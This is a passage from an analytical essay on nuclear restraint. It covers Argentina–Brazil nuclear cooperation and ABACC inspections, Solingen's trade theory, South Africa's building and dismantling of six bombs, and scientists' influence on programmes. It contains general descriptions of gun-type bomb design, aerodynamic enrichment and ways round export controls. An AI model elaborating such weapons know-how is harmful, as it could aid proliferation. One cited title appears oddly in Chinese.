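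The air force's part was harder to explain as civilian research. In August 1986 the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* reported that the air force had drilled two large shafts for nuclear tests at Serra do Cachimbo, in northern Brazil. The Brazilian government told Argentina that the shafts were for storing nuclear waste.

### Whether either country wanted a bomb

In *Argentina's nuclear ambition*, Hymans (2009) rejects what he describes as the conventional view, that Argentina must have wanted a bomb because it insisted on making its own nuclear fuel and resisted the NPT. In his theory, pride without fear makes leaders want nuclear technology but not the weapon. He had suspected that the enrichment plant was part of a weapons drive, and he questioned its founder, Conrado Varotto, for about two hours. In *Understanding the Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans recalls that Varotto finally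 told him that "the bomb is in the human heart or it isn't", though Varotto had every reason to defend his life's work.

*Argentina and the Bomb* (2000), a letter to the *Nonproliferation Review*, disputes Argentine ambassador Julio Carasales's claim that his country always kept to peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The letter accepts that no decree ever ordered a bomb, and that Argentines gradually reached a consensus that left little or no place for the weapon. But it says the conclusion that no weapons programme ever existed "stretches credulity".

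The missing decree is weak evidence either way, because a government that is only keeping its options open has no reason to issue one. In March 1979 Carlos Castro Madero, the head of Argentina's atomic energy commission, told reporters that the country could build a nuclear weapon if it wanted. After Britain defeated Argentina in the Falklands War of 1982, some Argentine officers discussed whether nuclear weapons could help them gain the islands. However, a committee that Alfonsín appointed in 1984 to investigate the commission concluded that the military government's nuclear policy had been entirely peaceful. This finding deserves some weight because Alfonsín was trying to bring the armed forces under control, and a scandal would have helped him. The evidence fits hedging better than a weapons programme, though it is hard to say how deliberate the hedging was.

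Hurtado argues in *Semi-periphery and capital-intensive advanced technologies* that American policymakers used the fear of proliferation to protect a nuclear market dominated by a few exporters. A commercial motive does not make the fear unfounded, but it is another reason to be careful with lists of states that supposedly wanted the bomb.

The evidence of interest in a bomb is stronger for Brazil. In September 1985 army general Leônidas Gonçalves and the president of the Senate both publicly supported building nuclear weapons. In 1990 the science minister revealed that the armed forces had given President Fernando Collor a secret 50-page document with plans for a weapons programme. Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, finds that the officers who favoured a bomb were never dominant. The navy won the struggle for money and authority over the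 nuclear programme, and it argued against weapons. It wanted reactors for submarines, so it had a reason to enrich uranium even without a bomb.

### A river, two generals and a congressman

For more than a decade, the two countries quarrelled mainly over water. Brazil and Paraguay were building the Itaipu dam on the Paraná River, a few kilometres upstream from Argentina, and Argentina objected. Between 1967 and 1979, officials tried and failed four times to draft a nuclear agreement. When Brazil suggested nuclear cooperation again in August 1979, Argentina replied that they must settle the dam dispute first, which they did in October. The following May, General João Figueiredo, Brazil's president, became the first Brazilian head of state to visit Argentina since 1935. He and General Jorge Videla signed the two countries' first nuclear agreement.

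Both generals needed peace on that border. Argentina had faced a possible war with Chile in late 1978, and Brazil was struggling with foreign debt and inflation. Both countries also resented a 1978 American law that cut off nuclear exports to countries, including theirs, that did not accept inspection of all their nuclear plants. According to Americas Quarterly (2015), the two governments found this denial of technology more threatening than each other's nuclear work.

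The idea of mutual inspection came from Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois, who travelled to both capitals in August 1977 and proposed that the two countries inspect each other outside the NPT. Brazil's foreign ministry dismissed the plan immediately, but the Argentines liked it and spent years trying to interest the Brazilians.

The Falklands War tested the new relationship early. Brazil condemned the Argentine invasion but supported Argentina's claim to the islands. After surrendering, Argentina asked the Brazilian embassy in London to represent its interests there, which suggests that it did not see Brazil as its main enemy. The defeat also discredited Argentina's military rulers and led to the election that Alfonsín won.

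### From the dam to the enrichment plants

Before Argentina announced its success at Pilcaniyeu, its president informed Figueiredo by letter, and Figueiredo sent his congratulations. The news still surprised Brazilian officials, who stepped up their own enrichment work. But a diplomat at the Brazilian embassy in Buenos Aires studied the electricity supply around the plant and concluded that it could not power enough compressors to enrich uranium on a significant scale.

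In May 1984 a Brazilian diplomat, Roberto Abdenur, unofficially proposed that both countries renounce nuclear explosions. Argentina agreed, but Brazil's foreign ministry could not find support at home and had to withdraw the proposal. A year later Argentina proposed mutual inspections, and Brazil answered that the matter was too sensitive. In October 1985 Argentina reported that a Brazilian military aircraft had twice left its route to fly over the plant at Pilcaniyeu, which suggests that someone in Brazil still wanted to know what was in it, even as the two countries cooperated.

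Alfonsín met José Sarney, Brazil's new civilian president, at Iguaçu in November 1985. Sarney's officials again refused to mention bilateral safeguards in the joint declaration and offered a working group instead. Alfonsín then volunteered to visit the Itaipu dam with Sarney, as a sign that the old dispute was over. The presidents did not begin visiting each other's sensitive nuclear plants until almost two years later.

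| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 1987 | Sarney visits Pilcaniyeu |
| September 1987 | Sarney's envoy tells Alfonsín that Brazil can enrich uranium, before the public announcement |
| April 1988 | Alfonsín visits Aramar, and the working group becomes a permanent committee |
| November 1988 | Sarney visits the reprocessing plant at Ezeiza |

Rex Nazareth, the head of Brazil's nuclear commission, had advised Sarney against returning Alfonsín's invitation. He feared, correctly, that one visit would create pressure for more openness. Rubens Ricupero, the envoy of September 1987, thought Brazil's success in enrichment made the next steps easier. Brazil's nuclear establishment had resisted any freeze while Argentina was ahead, but now, he said, "it was as if we had tied the game".

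The shafts at Cachimbo could have ended this cooperation. Adolfo Saracho, who handled nuclear affairs at Argentina's foreign ministry, said at the Rio meeting that relations were so good that his government asked for no further reassurance. But at an earlier conference, in 1996, nobody challenged the claim that the shafts caused serious concern on both sides. Memories may have softened since 1996, but Alfonsín invited Sarney to Pilcaniyeu less than a year after news of the shafts broke, which fits Saracho's account better.

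### How the inspections work

In 1990 officials from both nuclear commissions designed common rules for anyone who handled nuclear material in either country. A participant quoted in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session* recalled that at first they expected each commission to inspect the other country's plants, and had heard nothing about a new agency or international inspectors. In November 1990 Collor and the new Argentine president, Carlos Menem, signed a declaration that called for both.

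Argentina and Brazil created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) through an agreement signed in Guadalajara, Mexico, on 18 July 1991, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear threats. That December, the two governments, ABACC and the IAEA concluded a four-party safeguards agreement. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

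Inspectors check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons, as ABACC's *Our Work* explains. The basic method is bookkeeping:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock = unaccounted-for material

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 120 kg and ships 90 kg. It should have 530 kg left. If the inspectors measure 528 kg, they have to decide whether the 2 kg difference is a measurement error or a sign that uranium has been taken.

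Brazilians and Argentines inspect each other's plants. According to ABACC, each inspection has three stages. The inspectors first go to the agency for a briefing on the plant and collect their instruments and metal seals. At the plant they work alongside IAEA inspectors, and the operator accompanies them throughout. Afterwards they write a report and return the equipment. Kassenova's *Nuclear Safeguards in Brazil and Argentina* (2017) gives the number of facilities as 76. The timeline in ABACC's *3,000 inspections performed* (2026) lists the total of 3,000 inspections under 2018. Over 27 years, that averages about 110 inspections a year, or one or two for each facility.

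Each country's inspectors have a good reason to look closely at the other's programme, because a secret bomb would threaten their own country first. But both governments wanted protection from American pressure, so outsiders might suspect them of covering for each other. The IAEA's presence makes such collusion harder. Bookkeeping at declared plants can still miss a secret plant, and both countries had secret plants in the 1980s.

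Trust therefore had to come before inspection. *Three Decades of ABACC* (Gonzalez, de Araujo et al., 2024) describes the agency as the result of confidence-building and cooperation. The paper was written by ABACC staff, but the dates support it. Brazil refused inspections in 1985 and accepted them in 1990, after the presidents had visited the plants that each country had once kept secret.

### Solingen's theory of trade and the bomb

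Growing trust does not explain why the binding commitments came so quickly after 1989. Solingen (1994), in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, looks for an explanation in economic policy. She begins by noting that countries such as South Korea and Taiwan changed their nuclear policies while the threats they faced stayed much the same, which security explanations do not account for well. Superpower protection does not account for the pattern either, because Egypt, Argentina and Brazil gave up ambiguous nuclear policies without it, and superpower commitments did not persuade Israel, Iraq or North Korea to give up theirs.

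She divides governments by the groups that keep them in power. A liberalising coalition includes exporters, banks, large firms that can survive without state protection, finance officials and skilled professionals. These groups want foreign markets, loans and technology. An inward-looking coalition includes firms that compete with imports, state companies and their employees, unskilled workers, and politicians who depend on state patronage. It may also include parts of the armed forces and, in some regions, religious radicals.

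A suspicious nuclear programme affects liberalising and inward-looking coalitions differently. Since the 1970s, governments that refused full inspection have risked losing foreign technology, credit and investment. This hurts exporters and banks badly but matters much less to a firm that sells only at home behind a tariff. A large nuclear programme also supports the state companies and agencies that liberalisers want to shrink, so ending it saves money and weakens their opponents. Solingen therefore thinks that liberalisers see little benefit in nuclear ambiguity in the first place, and so are doing more than trading the bomb for foreign money. Inward-looking leaders can use the same programme to provide jobs and contracts, and to show voters or followers that the nation depends on nobody.

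For evidence from East Asia, she contrasts the two Koreas. South Korea was using foreign loans and markets to grow by more than 10 percent a year, and American sanctions would have endangered both the growth and the regime. North Korea made self-reliance its official creed. It joined the NPT in 1985 after a feeble attempt to open its economy, and in 1993 it announced its withdrawal after the economic ties it had hoped for did not appear.

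In 1974, Egypt adopted a policy of opening its economy and, with Iran, first proposed a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons. Iran stopped promoting the zone after its 1979 revolution. Iraq, where the state produced over 80 percent of national output, pursued a bomb despite having joined the NPT. Solingen finds that Israel's Labor-led governments were more open to such a zone than those led by the nationalist Likud party. But she accepts that it was not politically viable for Labor to give up the country's nuclear option before a general peace, so both kinds of coalition kept it.

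Solingen presents the relationship as probabilistic and applies it only to "fence-sitters", undecided states outside the original five nuclear powers. She notes that most governments mix the two economic strategies, and she does not try to explain which coalition wins power. She also notes that trade does not always bring restraint, since China joined the world economy while resisting other international rules.

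The Asian evidence is weaker than she suggests. Park ratified the NPT in 1975 mainly to obtain a Canadian reactor and kept South Korea's weapons project until December 1976, but she treats the ratification and the end of the project as a single response to American threats. Park's government was already promoting exports when it began the project. Taiwan, which she considers a similar case, started its second programme in the 1980s, when its economy depended on trade. Dependence on trade made both governments give in to American threats, but it did not stop them from starting weapons programmes.

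India fits her theory better. In 1994 she pointed to the Bharatiya Janata Party, then in opposition, which wanted both to ban foreign loans and imports and to build nuclear weapons. A government led by that party tested nuclear weapons in 1998, but it also continued to open the economy, which we would not expect from her theory.

### Testing the theory on the dates

Argentina and Brazil offer a good test, because their economic policies changed several times during the rapprochement.

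| Step | Argentina | Brazil | Does it fit Solingen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nuclear agreement, 1980 | Military rule with market reforms | Military rule, with foreign loans and exports but also protected industry | Partly |
| Presidential visits, 1987–88 | Alfonsín's mixed policy | Sarney's nationalist policy and a halt to debt payments | Poorly for Brazil |
| Declaration and ABACC, 1990–91 | Menem's rapid liberalisation | Collor's rapid liberalisation | Well |

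The early years are the hardest for Solingen's theory to explain. Videla's economy minister, José Martínez de Hoz, was a committed market reformer, and under him Argentina signed the agreement with Brazil. But in those years Argentina was also working on secret enrichment and started the plant at Ezeiza. Solingen replies that the navy protected the nuclear programme from the reformers. That is plausible, but it means the reformers did not control the policy her theory is supposed to explain. Brazil's president, Sarney, stopped payments on the foreign debt in 1987 and toured Argentina's plant at Pilcaniyeu the same year, so an inward-looking president could also cooperate.

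Solingen can answer that she is explaining binding commitments, and that under Sarney and Alfonsín both economic reform and nuclear cooperation moved slowly. Brazil refused inspections in those years and continued its parallel programme. Later events also support her. Itamar Franco, who replaced Collor in 1992, courted nationalists and the military, yet Brazil's lower house approved the inspection agreements in late 1993 under heavy pressure from the foreign and economic ministries.

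Menem and Collor also inherited a great deal from their predecessors, who by 1989 had opened the sensitive plants and set up a permanent committee. Brazil's 1988 constitution already allowed only peaceful nuclear work. Economic reform probably explains why the new presidents were willing to sign quickly, but they would have had much less to sign without the previous ten years of cooperation.

### Democracy and the missing enemy

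Democratisation also came too late to explain how the cooperation began. Two military rulers signed the agreement of 1980, and Abdenur made his proposal while Figueiredo was still in office. Elected governments do not always cooperate. Solingen notes that democratic administrations in India and Pakistan failed to agree on giving up nuclear weapons.

Democracy did speed up the opening of the two programmes. Alfonsín and Sarney both wanted more authority over their armed forces, and opening military plants to a foreign president was one way to assert it. A freer press also helped, since *Folha* exposed the shafts at Cachimbo.

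The lack of a deadly rivalry best explains why the cooperation began. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) summarises the new evidence as showing that the two countries' political rivalry never became a nuclear one. Argentina had more to fear from Chile and Britain than from Brazil. Each government also knew that the other had only small pilot plants, so neither expected the other to have a bomb soon. Mallea and his co-editors leave open how Brazil would have reacted if Argentina's Pilcaniyeu plant had been able to enrich uranium on an industrial scale.

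This makes the case less useful as a model for enemies who already fear each other's weapons. India and Pakistan could copy ABACC's rules, but they would first need the confidence in each other that Argentina and Brazil built over ten years, and those two started with much less fear of each other.

### The submarine

The Brazilian navy never gave up its plan for a nuclear-powered submarine, which creates a problem for inspectors. The NPT forbids nuclear weapons but not nuclear propulsion, and Brazil's agreement with ABACC and the IAEA allows special procedures for material used in a submarine. Inspectors cannot check fuel while the vessel is at sea, and navies do not like to show outsiders their reactors. A dishonest government could claim that uranium was in a submarine when it was in a weapons workshop.

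The navy has planned to use low-enriched fuel, which reduces the danger, but Brazil could enrich the fuel further in its own centrifuges. The parties have to agree on how to account for the fuel before it goes aboard and after it comes out, and on what inspectors may see in between. Other countries without nuclear weapons that want nuclear-powered submarines, including South Korea, will probably ask for similar terms.

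## South Africa: the state that built six bombs and dismantled them

South Africa finished six nuclear bombs in the 1980s and partly built a seventh, then dismantled them all. It is the only state to have given up nuclear weapons that it built itself. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up nuclear weapons, but they had inherited theirs from the Soviet Union. F. W. de Klerk ordered the dismantling soon after he became president in September 1989. His government joined the NPT in July 1991 and admitted in March 1993 that the bombs had existed.

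South Africa's reasons for dismantling its bombs are hard to separate, because the military threat to the country and the rule of its white minority were ending at the same time. Written records are also limited, since the government destroyed about 12,000 documents on the programme, according to South African History Online. Historians therefore rely heavily on accounts by the people who ran it, such as Waldo Stumpf (1995), who headed the state's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that dismantled the bombs.

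### The plant at Valindaba

South Africa was a large uranium producer, and its nuclear scientists saw enrichment as a way to get more value from its uranium. By 1969 they had a method that worked in the laboratory. They mixed uranium gas with hydrogen and blew it at high speed into a tube, where the swirling drove the heavier molecules towards the wall, as in a centrifuge, although the tube itself didn't turn. Work on a pilot plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria, began in 1971. The whole plant was running by March 1977 and produced its first highly enriched uranium ten months later. In August 1979 a reaction between the uranium gas and the hydrogen stopped the plant, and it produced no more weapons material until July 1981.

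The work on explosives began as a civilian project. The United States was then promoting nuclear explosions for construction, and in 1971 South Africa's minister of mines approved a study of the idea. In 1974 Prime Minister John Vorster approved the development of a device and a site to test it. Stumpf says the aim officially remained peaceful until about 1977. But according to a chronology by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, de Klerk and the IAEA's inspectors dated the start of a weapons programme to 1974, and an American intelligence report dated it to 1973.

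Stumpf emphasises the build-up of Cuban troops in Angola from 1975 and the American refusal in 1976 to supply more fuel for a research reactor. If Vorster already wanted a deterrent in 1974, neither pressure can have caused his decision, although they may have strengthened it.

### A simple bomb and a shortage of uranium

The South Africans chose a gun-type bomb, the same type that the United States dropped on Hiroshima. It contains two pieces of highly enriched uranium, each too small to sustain a chain reaction. A propellant charge fires one piece down a barrel into the other, and together they are large enough to explode. The main alternative, an implosion bomb, squeezes its core with precisely timed explosives. It needs less material but is much harder to get right.

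A gun-type bomb is simple enough to trust without a nuclear test, and the Americans had not tested theirs before Hiroshima. Engineers can fire the gun with uranium that cannot explode and separately measure how close the real pieces come to a chain reaction. The South Africans simplified the design further by leaving out the neutron initiator, which starts the chain reaction at the right moment.

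The design used a lot of uranium, so the supply of fissile material limited the pace of production, as it did in the other programmes. Armscor, the state arms company, took over building the bombs in 1979 and finished its first in December 1982. After that it completed less than one a year, which matched the output of the enrichment plant.

Export controls did little to hinder work on the bomb itself. In *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program*, a study for the US Department of Energy, Pabian (1995) reports that technicians deliberately used ordinary machine tools because Western intelligence agencies watched sales of controlled ones. They also found ways to cut a three-dimensional part on a machine built for two dimensions. The enrichment plant was more vulnerable to controls because it depended on foreign equipment, but it was nearly complete when exporting countries began to control such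 goods in 1974. Pabian thinks that strict controls in the early 1970s would have seriously hampered the programme. Later controls may have kept South Africa from building an implosion weapon.

The bombs were cheap. Stumpf put the total cost at less than 680 million rand over ten years, about $200 million at 1995 exchange rates. The African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against white rule, disputed the official figures, saying the government had hidden millions more in other budgets. Even if the true cost was several times higher, a middle-sized industrial country could afford six simple bombs. Swedish and Swiss planners had costed arsenals of 50 to 400 warheads, which partly explains why the bomb looked expensive to their governments.

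### The shafts in the Kalahari

Engineers drilled two test shafts more than 700 feet deep at Vastrap, a military base in the Kalahari Desert, according to the Nuclear Museum. Soviet satellites detected the preparations in August 1977, and the Soviet Union alerted the United States. Both governments pressured Vorster, who had the site abandoned that month.

The planned test that the superpowers interrupted was a rehearsal and would not have caused a nuclear explosion. Valindaba had not yet produced any highly enriched uranium, so the scientists meant to fire a full-size device loaded with depleted uranium, the material left over after enrichment. A nuclear test could have followed about two years later, since the first device received its highly enriched uranium in November 1979.

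The discovery stopped the test, but the programme continued. In November 1977 the UN Security Council imposed a mandatory arms embargo. Pabian argues that the public humiliation made South Africa's leaders more determined to have the bomb and led them to hide the work better under Armscor. That may be partly right, but Vorster had already approved an explosive device in 1974, so it is hard to say what his government would have done if nobody had noticed the shafts.

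The United States also had few penalties left to threaten. It had already stopped supplying the research reactor, and a 1978 law blocked the fuel it had contracted to provide for the Koeberg nuclear power station, although both sites were under IAEA inspection. South Africa responded by building a second enrichment plant to make its own reactor fuel. Stumpf says that Washington lost what leverage it had by taking these measures. He had an interest in blaming the Americans, but Pabian broadly agrees with him. South Africa was an outcast because of apartheid and had no reason to expect that giving up the bomb would change this. In the earlier rule, B < C + pS, p was high because outsiders had detected the programme, but most of the penalty S was already in force and would have stayed in force even if South Africa had given up the bomb. South Korea still had American loans and an alliance to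 lose.

On 22 September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic, the pattern of light that a nuclear explosion produces. Many people suspected South Africa. Stumpf denies it, pointing out that the only device available received its uranium two months after the flash. The later inspections offer his account some support, because a test would have used a bomb's worth of uranium, which the inspectors should have found missing. This evidence does not rule out a test by another country.

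### A strategy aimed at Washington

South Africa's leaders wanted their six bombs to frighten Western governments into helping them if Soviet-backed forces attacked. They did not expect to win a war with the bombs. The strategy had three stages.

| Stage | Circumstances | What the government would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low military threat | Neither confirm nor deny that it had the bomb |
| 2 | Soviet-backed forces threaten South Africa or Namibia, which it controlled | Tell the United States and other Western powers in secret, and ask for help |
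| 3 | The help does not come | Announce the bomb or test one underground |

*White Elephants* (Babbage, 2004) reports that the third stage went further, and that if a test failed to bring help, South Africa would explode a bomb over the ocean 1,000 km to the south and then threaten to use others on the battlefield. Stumpf says the government never intended to use the bombs offensively, because it knew this would bring massive retaliation.

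The sources also disagree about when the strategy took shape. Stumpf says the head of government approved it in April 1978. Babbage relies on interviews by the political scientist Peter Liberman, in which André Buys, the manager of the bomb factory, recalled setting up a group in 1983 because nobody had worked out a proper strategy. The government approved the group's plan in 1986 or 1987. Both accounts could be true if the 1978 version was only an outline. Either way, Armscor was building bombs before anyone had decided in detail what to do with them, much as the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes had advanced before there was any plan for their weapons.

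South Africa came closest to leaving the first stage in 1988. Cuba had sent another 15,000 troops to Angola, where South African forces were fighting, and by late May it had about 12,000 soldiers and 200 tanks near the Namibian border. The two sides agreed a ceasefire on 5 August. Eight days later the foreign minister, Pik Botha, told reporters in Vienna that his country had the "capability to make" a nuclear weapon. In September and October workers built an iron shed over one of the Kalahari shafts, pumped out the water and inspected the shaft.

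Renfrew Christie, a South African professor, concluded that the threat of a test had driven the Cubans out of Angola. Pabian shows that this conclusion depends on a wrong date. Armscor first said that the work at the shaft took place in 1987, but later information dates it to after the ceasefire. The shed was probably a precaution in case the peace broke down, as the South Africans said.

### De Klerk's decision

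President P. W. Botha, Vorster's successor, had capped the arsenal at seven bombs in September 1985 and restricted work on more advanced designs to theory. Stumpf sees this as possibly the first sign of a reversal. But Armscor kept looking for new ways to deliver the bombs. By 1989 it had a new $10 million weapons plant and plans for a mobile ballistic missile, which the government had not approved. Botha's officials were also discussing the NPT with the treaty's three sponsors, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. According to an assessment written shortly before September 1988 and summarised in Nonpro Archive (2023), South Africa would probably keep its weapons capability even if it joined the treaty.

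Botha had a stroke in January 1989, and de Klerk took over as president that September. Within two weeks, de Klerk appointed experts to review the deterrent, and in November he approved their advice to scrap it. The enrichment plant closed on 1 February 1990. Technicians began dismantling the bombs in July and had nearly finished by the end of June 1991. A retired academic independently audited the process. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July. The last of the weapons uranium went back to the Atomic Energy Corporation on 5 September, eleven days before the government signed its safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

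Diplomacy took longer than the engineering. *Disarming Apartheid*, for which Robin Möser used South African archives and interviewed de Klerk, attributes the delay partly to fear of a backlash from white conservatives, according to a review by MacKinnon (2025). The government also wanted the neighbouring black-ruled states to sign first so it could present the treaty at home as a political win. Washington and Moscow worked together to make them sign.

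De Klerk kept the bombs secret for almost two more years. Stumpf argues that this was legal, because the NPT applies only from the day a state joins and the IAEA had asked about nuclear material, not past projects. ANC members and others argued that joining the treaty was not enough to reassure them. On 24 March 1993 de Klerk told parliament about the programme and invited the inspectors to examine whatever remained of it.

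### Checking the uranium afterwards

The IAEA had to find out whether South Africa had declared all of its weapons uranium, at a time when the bombs no longer existed and the plant had closed. Its team used the same kind of bookkeeping as ABACC's inspectors, but applied it to the uranium-235 that had passed through the plant over its whole working life:

uranium-235 in the natural uranium fed in = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses

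The difficulty came from the waste, more than 270 cylinders of depleted uranium that together contained far more uranium-235 than the weapons material did. Nobody had measured the waste accurately because it was nearly worthless.

Invented figures show why this matters. Suppose a plant takes in natural uranium containing 2,000 kg of uranium-235, and inspectors measure 1,500 kg in the waste. The remaining 500 kg should be in the product or in known losses. But if the measurement of the waste could be wrong by 3 percent, the uncertainty is

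1,500 kg × 3% = 45 kg

By the IAEA's measure of 25 kg, that is nearly two bombs' worth, from a small error in measuring scrap.

IAEA inspectors first arrived in November 1991. In 1992 they reported no evidence that the declaration was incomplete, but their uranium balances for both enrichment plants showed apparent discrepancies, according to the IAEA's 1993 report. They made four more visits and went through the pilot plant's old operating records with its staff. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research institute, reports that by September 1993 they had concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced was consistent with the amount declared.

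After De Klerk's admission, the IAEA added nuclear weapons experts to its team, which now also had to assess the weapons programme itself, according to three IAEA officials, von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995), in *在南非的核查*. The inspectors checked that South Africa had destroyed the bomb hardware, and they supervised the destruction of the two Kalahari shafts.

"Consistent with" is weaker than proof, because a balance with measurement error cannot rule out a small hidden stock. The result also depended on the cooperation of South Africa, which offered access "anywhere, any time, any place – within reason" and opened its records. Inspectors could not have done the same work in a country that had burned its operating logs or refused to let them talk to the engineers.

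South Africa kept the uranium. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019), some of it has fuelled the research reactor and helped to make medical isotopes, and the exact amount is still secret. The news site Polity reported in *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024) that the country still owned some that year, and MacKinnon notes that American efforts to get it have repeatedly failed.

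### Three motives

De Klerk explained the decision by saying that the threat had gone. In December 1988, after American mediation, South Africa accepted independence for Namibia in exchange for the withdrawal of Cuban troops from Angola. The Soviet Union was also cutting its aid to Angola, Mozambique and the ANC. In his memoirs de Klerk wrote that keeping the bomb no longer made sense, "if it ever had in the first place". Möser's archival work also points to the fading threat as the main cause, and the timing fits, since de Klerk ordered his review nine months after the settlement. Pabian and NTI also list the collapse of the Soviet Union among the causes, but that came two years after the decision, so only the earlier Soviet retreat can have influenced it.

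Liberman interviewed dozens of South African policymakers for *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (2001) and finds this explanation less convincing. He notes that keeping a few bombs would not have endangered the country, and that scrapping them saved little money. Officials put the cost at about 70 million rand a year. The fading threat explains why South Africa could do without its bombs, but not why it dismantled them instead of storing them.

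South Africa's wish to end its isolation helps to fill this gap. It could join the NPT only as a state without nuclear weapons, and joining would bring in inspectors, so it could not safely keep even one bomb. Its foreign ministry argued that disarming would make the country "a respected member of the international community", a phrase that *A theory of nuclear disarmament* (2021) quotes from an archival study. Stumpf concedes that the sanctions were mainly a response to apartheid, and says that joining the treaty without political reform would have brought no real benefit. De Klerk was starting that reform, so he stood to gain from joining in a way that Vorster and Botha had not.

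Babbage prefers a third motive, that de Klerk did not want to leave the bomb to a black government. She draws on the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, who found that new democracies join human rights courts to constrain the governments that follow them. In her view, the NPT constrained the ANC in the same way. Pabian also thinks the government must have worried about a radical faction, "black or white", inheriting the weapons, though it never officially said so. In late 1992 newspapers reported fears that an ANC government might pass weapons uranium to Libya, Cuba, Iran or the Palestine Liberation Organization to settle old political debts.

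There is little direct evidence for this motive. One official told the researchers David Albright and Mark Hibbs that South Africa joined the treaty out of "concern" for the future, which could mean several things. Möser allows that some white security officials may have had such fears, but he found no sign of them in the archives or his interviews. This lack of evidence is not conclusive, because the government had shredded much of the record and few officials would tell a historian that they had not trusted black politicians with the bomb. MacKinnon adds that Möser made little use of ANC sources, and that the ANC had taken a clear position in favour of disarmament.

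The government's decision to keep the uranium counts against the strongest version of Babbage's argument, that the government's overriding aim was to deny the ANC the bomb. It could have sold the material abroad or diluted it, but it left its successors the part of a bomb that is hardest to make. Babbage could reply that the material was by then under inspection, so an ANC government could not have used it without being noticed.

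Liberman tested three explanations, based on security, the interests of the nuclear organisations, and international pressure. He found some support for each and concluded that the case cannot show which is right. The organisations' interests explain the final decision least well, because atomic energy and arms officials resisted disarmament in private and de Klerk overruled them. The fading threat and the new value of NPT membership are together enough to explain his decision. Fear of an ANC bomb may have made him act faster, but it is not needed to explain why he disarmed.

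### A secret arsenal with no public defenders

South Africa shows that a government can reverse course even after it has built weapons and a working factory, and has officials who want to keep both. But its bombs were easier to give up than most. *A theory of nuclear disarmament* defines a hard case as a state that dismantles its whole arsenal despite strong vested interests and a public culture that values the weapons. South Africa meets the first condition and most of the second, but it had no such public culture. Only about 400 people worked on the programme at any one time, and no politician had publicly told voters that their safety depended on it, so De Klerk had to persuade only a small circle. A British or French leader would have to argue against decades of official statements that the bomb is essential.

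The case also cannot show which of the changes around 1989 was necessary for disarmament, because the settlement over Angola and Namibia, the Soviet retreat, the start of reform and the new president all came within about a year. Botha's response to the fading threat would have been the best test, since he had built most of the arsenal and was not planning to hand over power, but he had a stroke a month after the settlement.

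## Scientists and atomic energy agencies: who pushed and who held back

De Klerk could overrule the officials who wanted to keep South Africa's bombs partly because the bombs already existed and he could judge their value. A leader deciding whether to start a programme knows much less. He has to ask physicists and engineers whether a bomb is possible, how long it would take and what it would cost, and he usually cannot check their answers. Many of those experts work for an atomic energy agency, which can expect more money, staff and reactors if the government wants to keep a weapons option.

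Gaurav Kampani argues that secrecy makes the problem worse by keeping a programme away from the institutions that would normally test an expert's claims. His argument appears in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), a set of reviews of a book by Hymans.

### Bhabha's prices

Lavoy's *Nuclear Proliferation over the Next Decade* calls people who campaign for a bomb "nuclear mythmakers". They say that their country is insecure or lacks standing, and that the bomb is the best remedy. They also argue that the country can build and afford the bomb, and connect it to things their compatriots already value. If they convince the leaders, the state is likely to seek the weapon. Opponents can spread a rival myth, such as the claim that a bomb would make the country less safe. Lavoy distinguishes beliefs about what a bomb would achieve from beliefs about whether the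 country could build it, pay for it and cope with the foreign reaction. Nuclear scientists have a special advantage in arguing about technical feasibility and cost, because few politicians can contradict them.

One of his main examples is Bhabha, India's atomic energy chief. From 1959 Bhabha claimed that India could explode a device within 18 months of a decision to do so. A week after China's test in October 1964, he put the price of a 10-kiloton bomb at $368,000. At that price, fifty bombs would have cost

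50 × $368,000 = $18.4 million

This is close to the figure of under $21 million that Sagan quotes. Lavoy says the realistic cost per bomb was about ten times higher than Bhabha's figure, while the government estimate in Sagan's article is only two to four times higher. According to Lavoy, Bhabha had won so much support by early 1965 that Prime Minister Shastri had to let him start designing devices. Bhabha and Shastri both died within a year, which slowed the work.

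Lavoy's model is hard to refute because its last condition, that the mythmakers convince the leaders, is almost the same as the decision he wants to explain. He also names Waldo Stumpf as a South African mythmaker, which is odd because Stumpf chaired the committee that dismantled the bombs. The argument about feasibility is more useful, since historians can compare an expert's estimate with what happened later.

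### When politicians interfere

Scientists also matter after a government has decided to build. Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, counts 17 serious attempts to build a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded when he wrote, taking about 17 years on average, and Iran's attempt was still unresolved. The technology was older and better known by then, so he looks to management for an explanation.

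Hymans argues that a weapons project runs well when its leaders let the scientists control their own work, give them ample resources, and win their commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. Political interference is more likely in what he calls neo-patrimonial states, where institutions are too weak to restrain a ruler's arbitrary power. In Iraq, political control became stifling after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law took over the programme in 1987. In China, General Nie Rongzhen protected his scientists from Mao's politics, and they built a bomb.

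Kampani objects that Saddam largely left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they achieved little. He blames the chief scientist's authoritarian management and Iraq's weak industry. Another reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, points out that the Soviet Union was neo-patrimonial but had the second fastest programme in history. Hymans replies in the same roundtable that weak institutions make interference likely but that an exceptional manager can prevent it. His reply is reasonable, but it makes his theory less useful for predicting which projects will fail.

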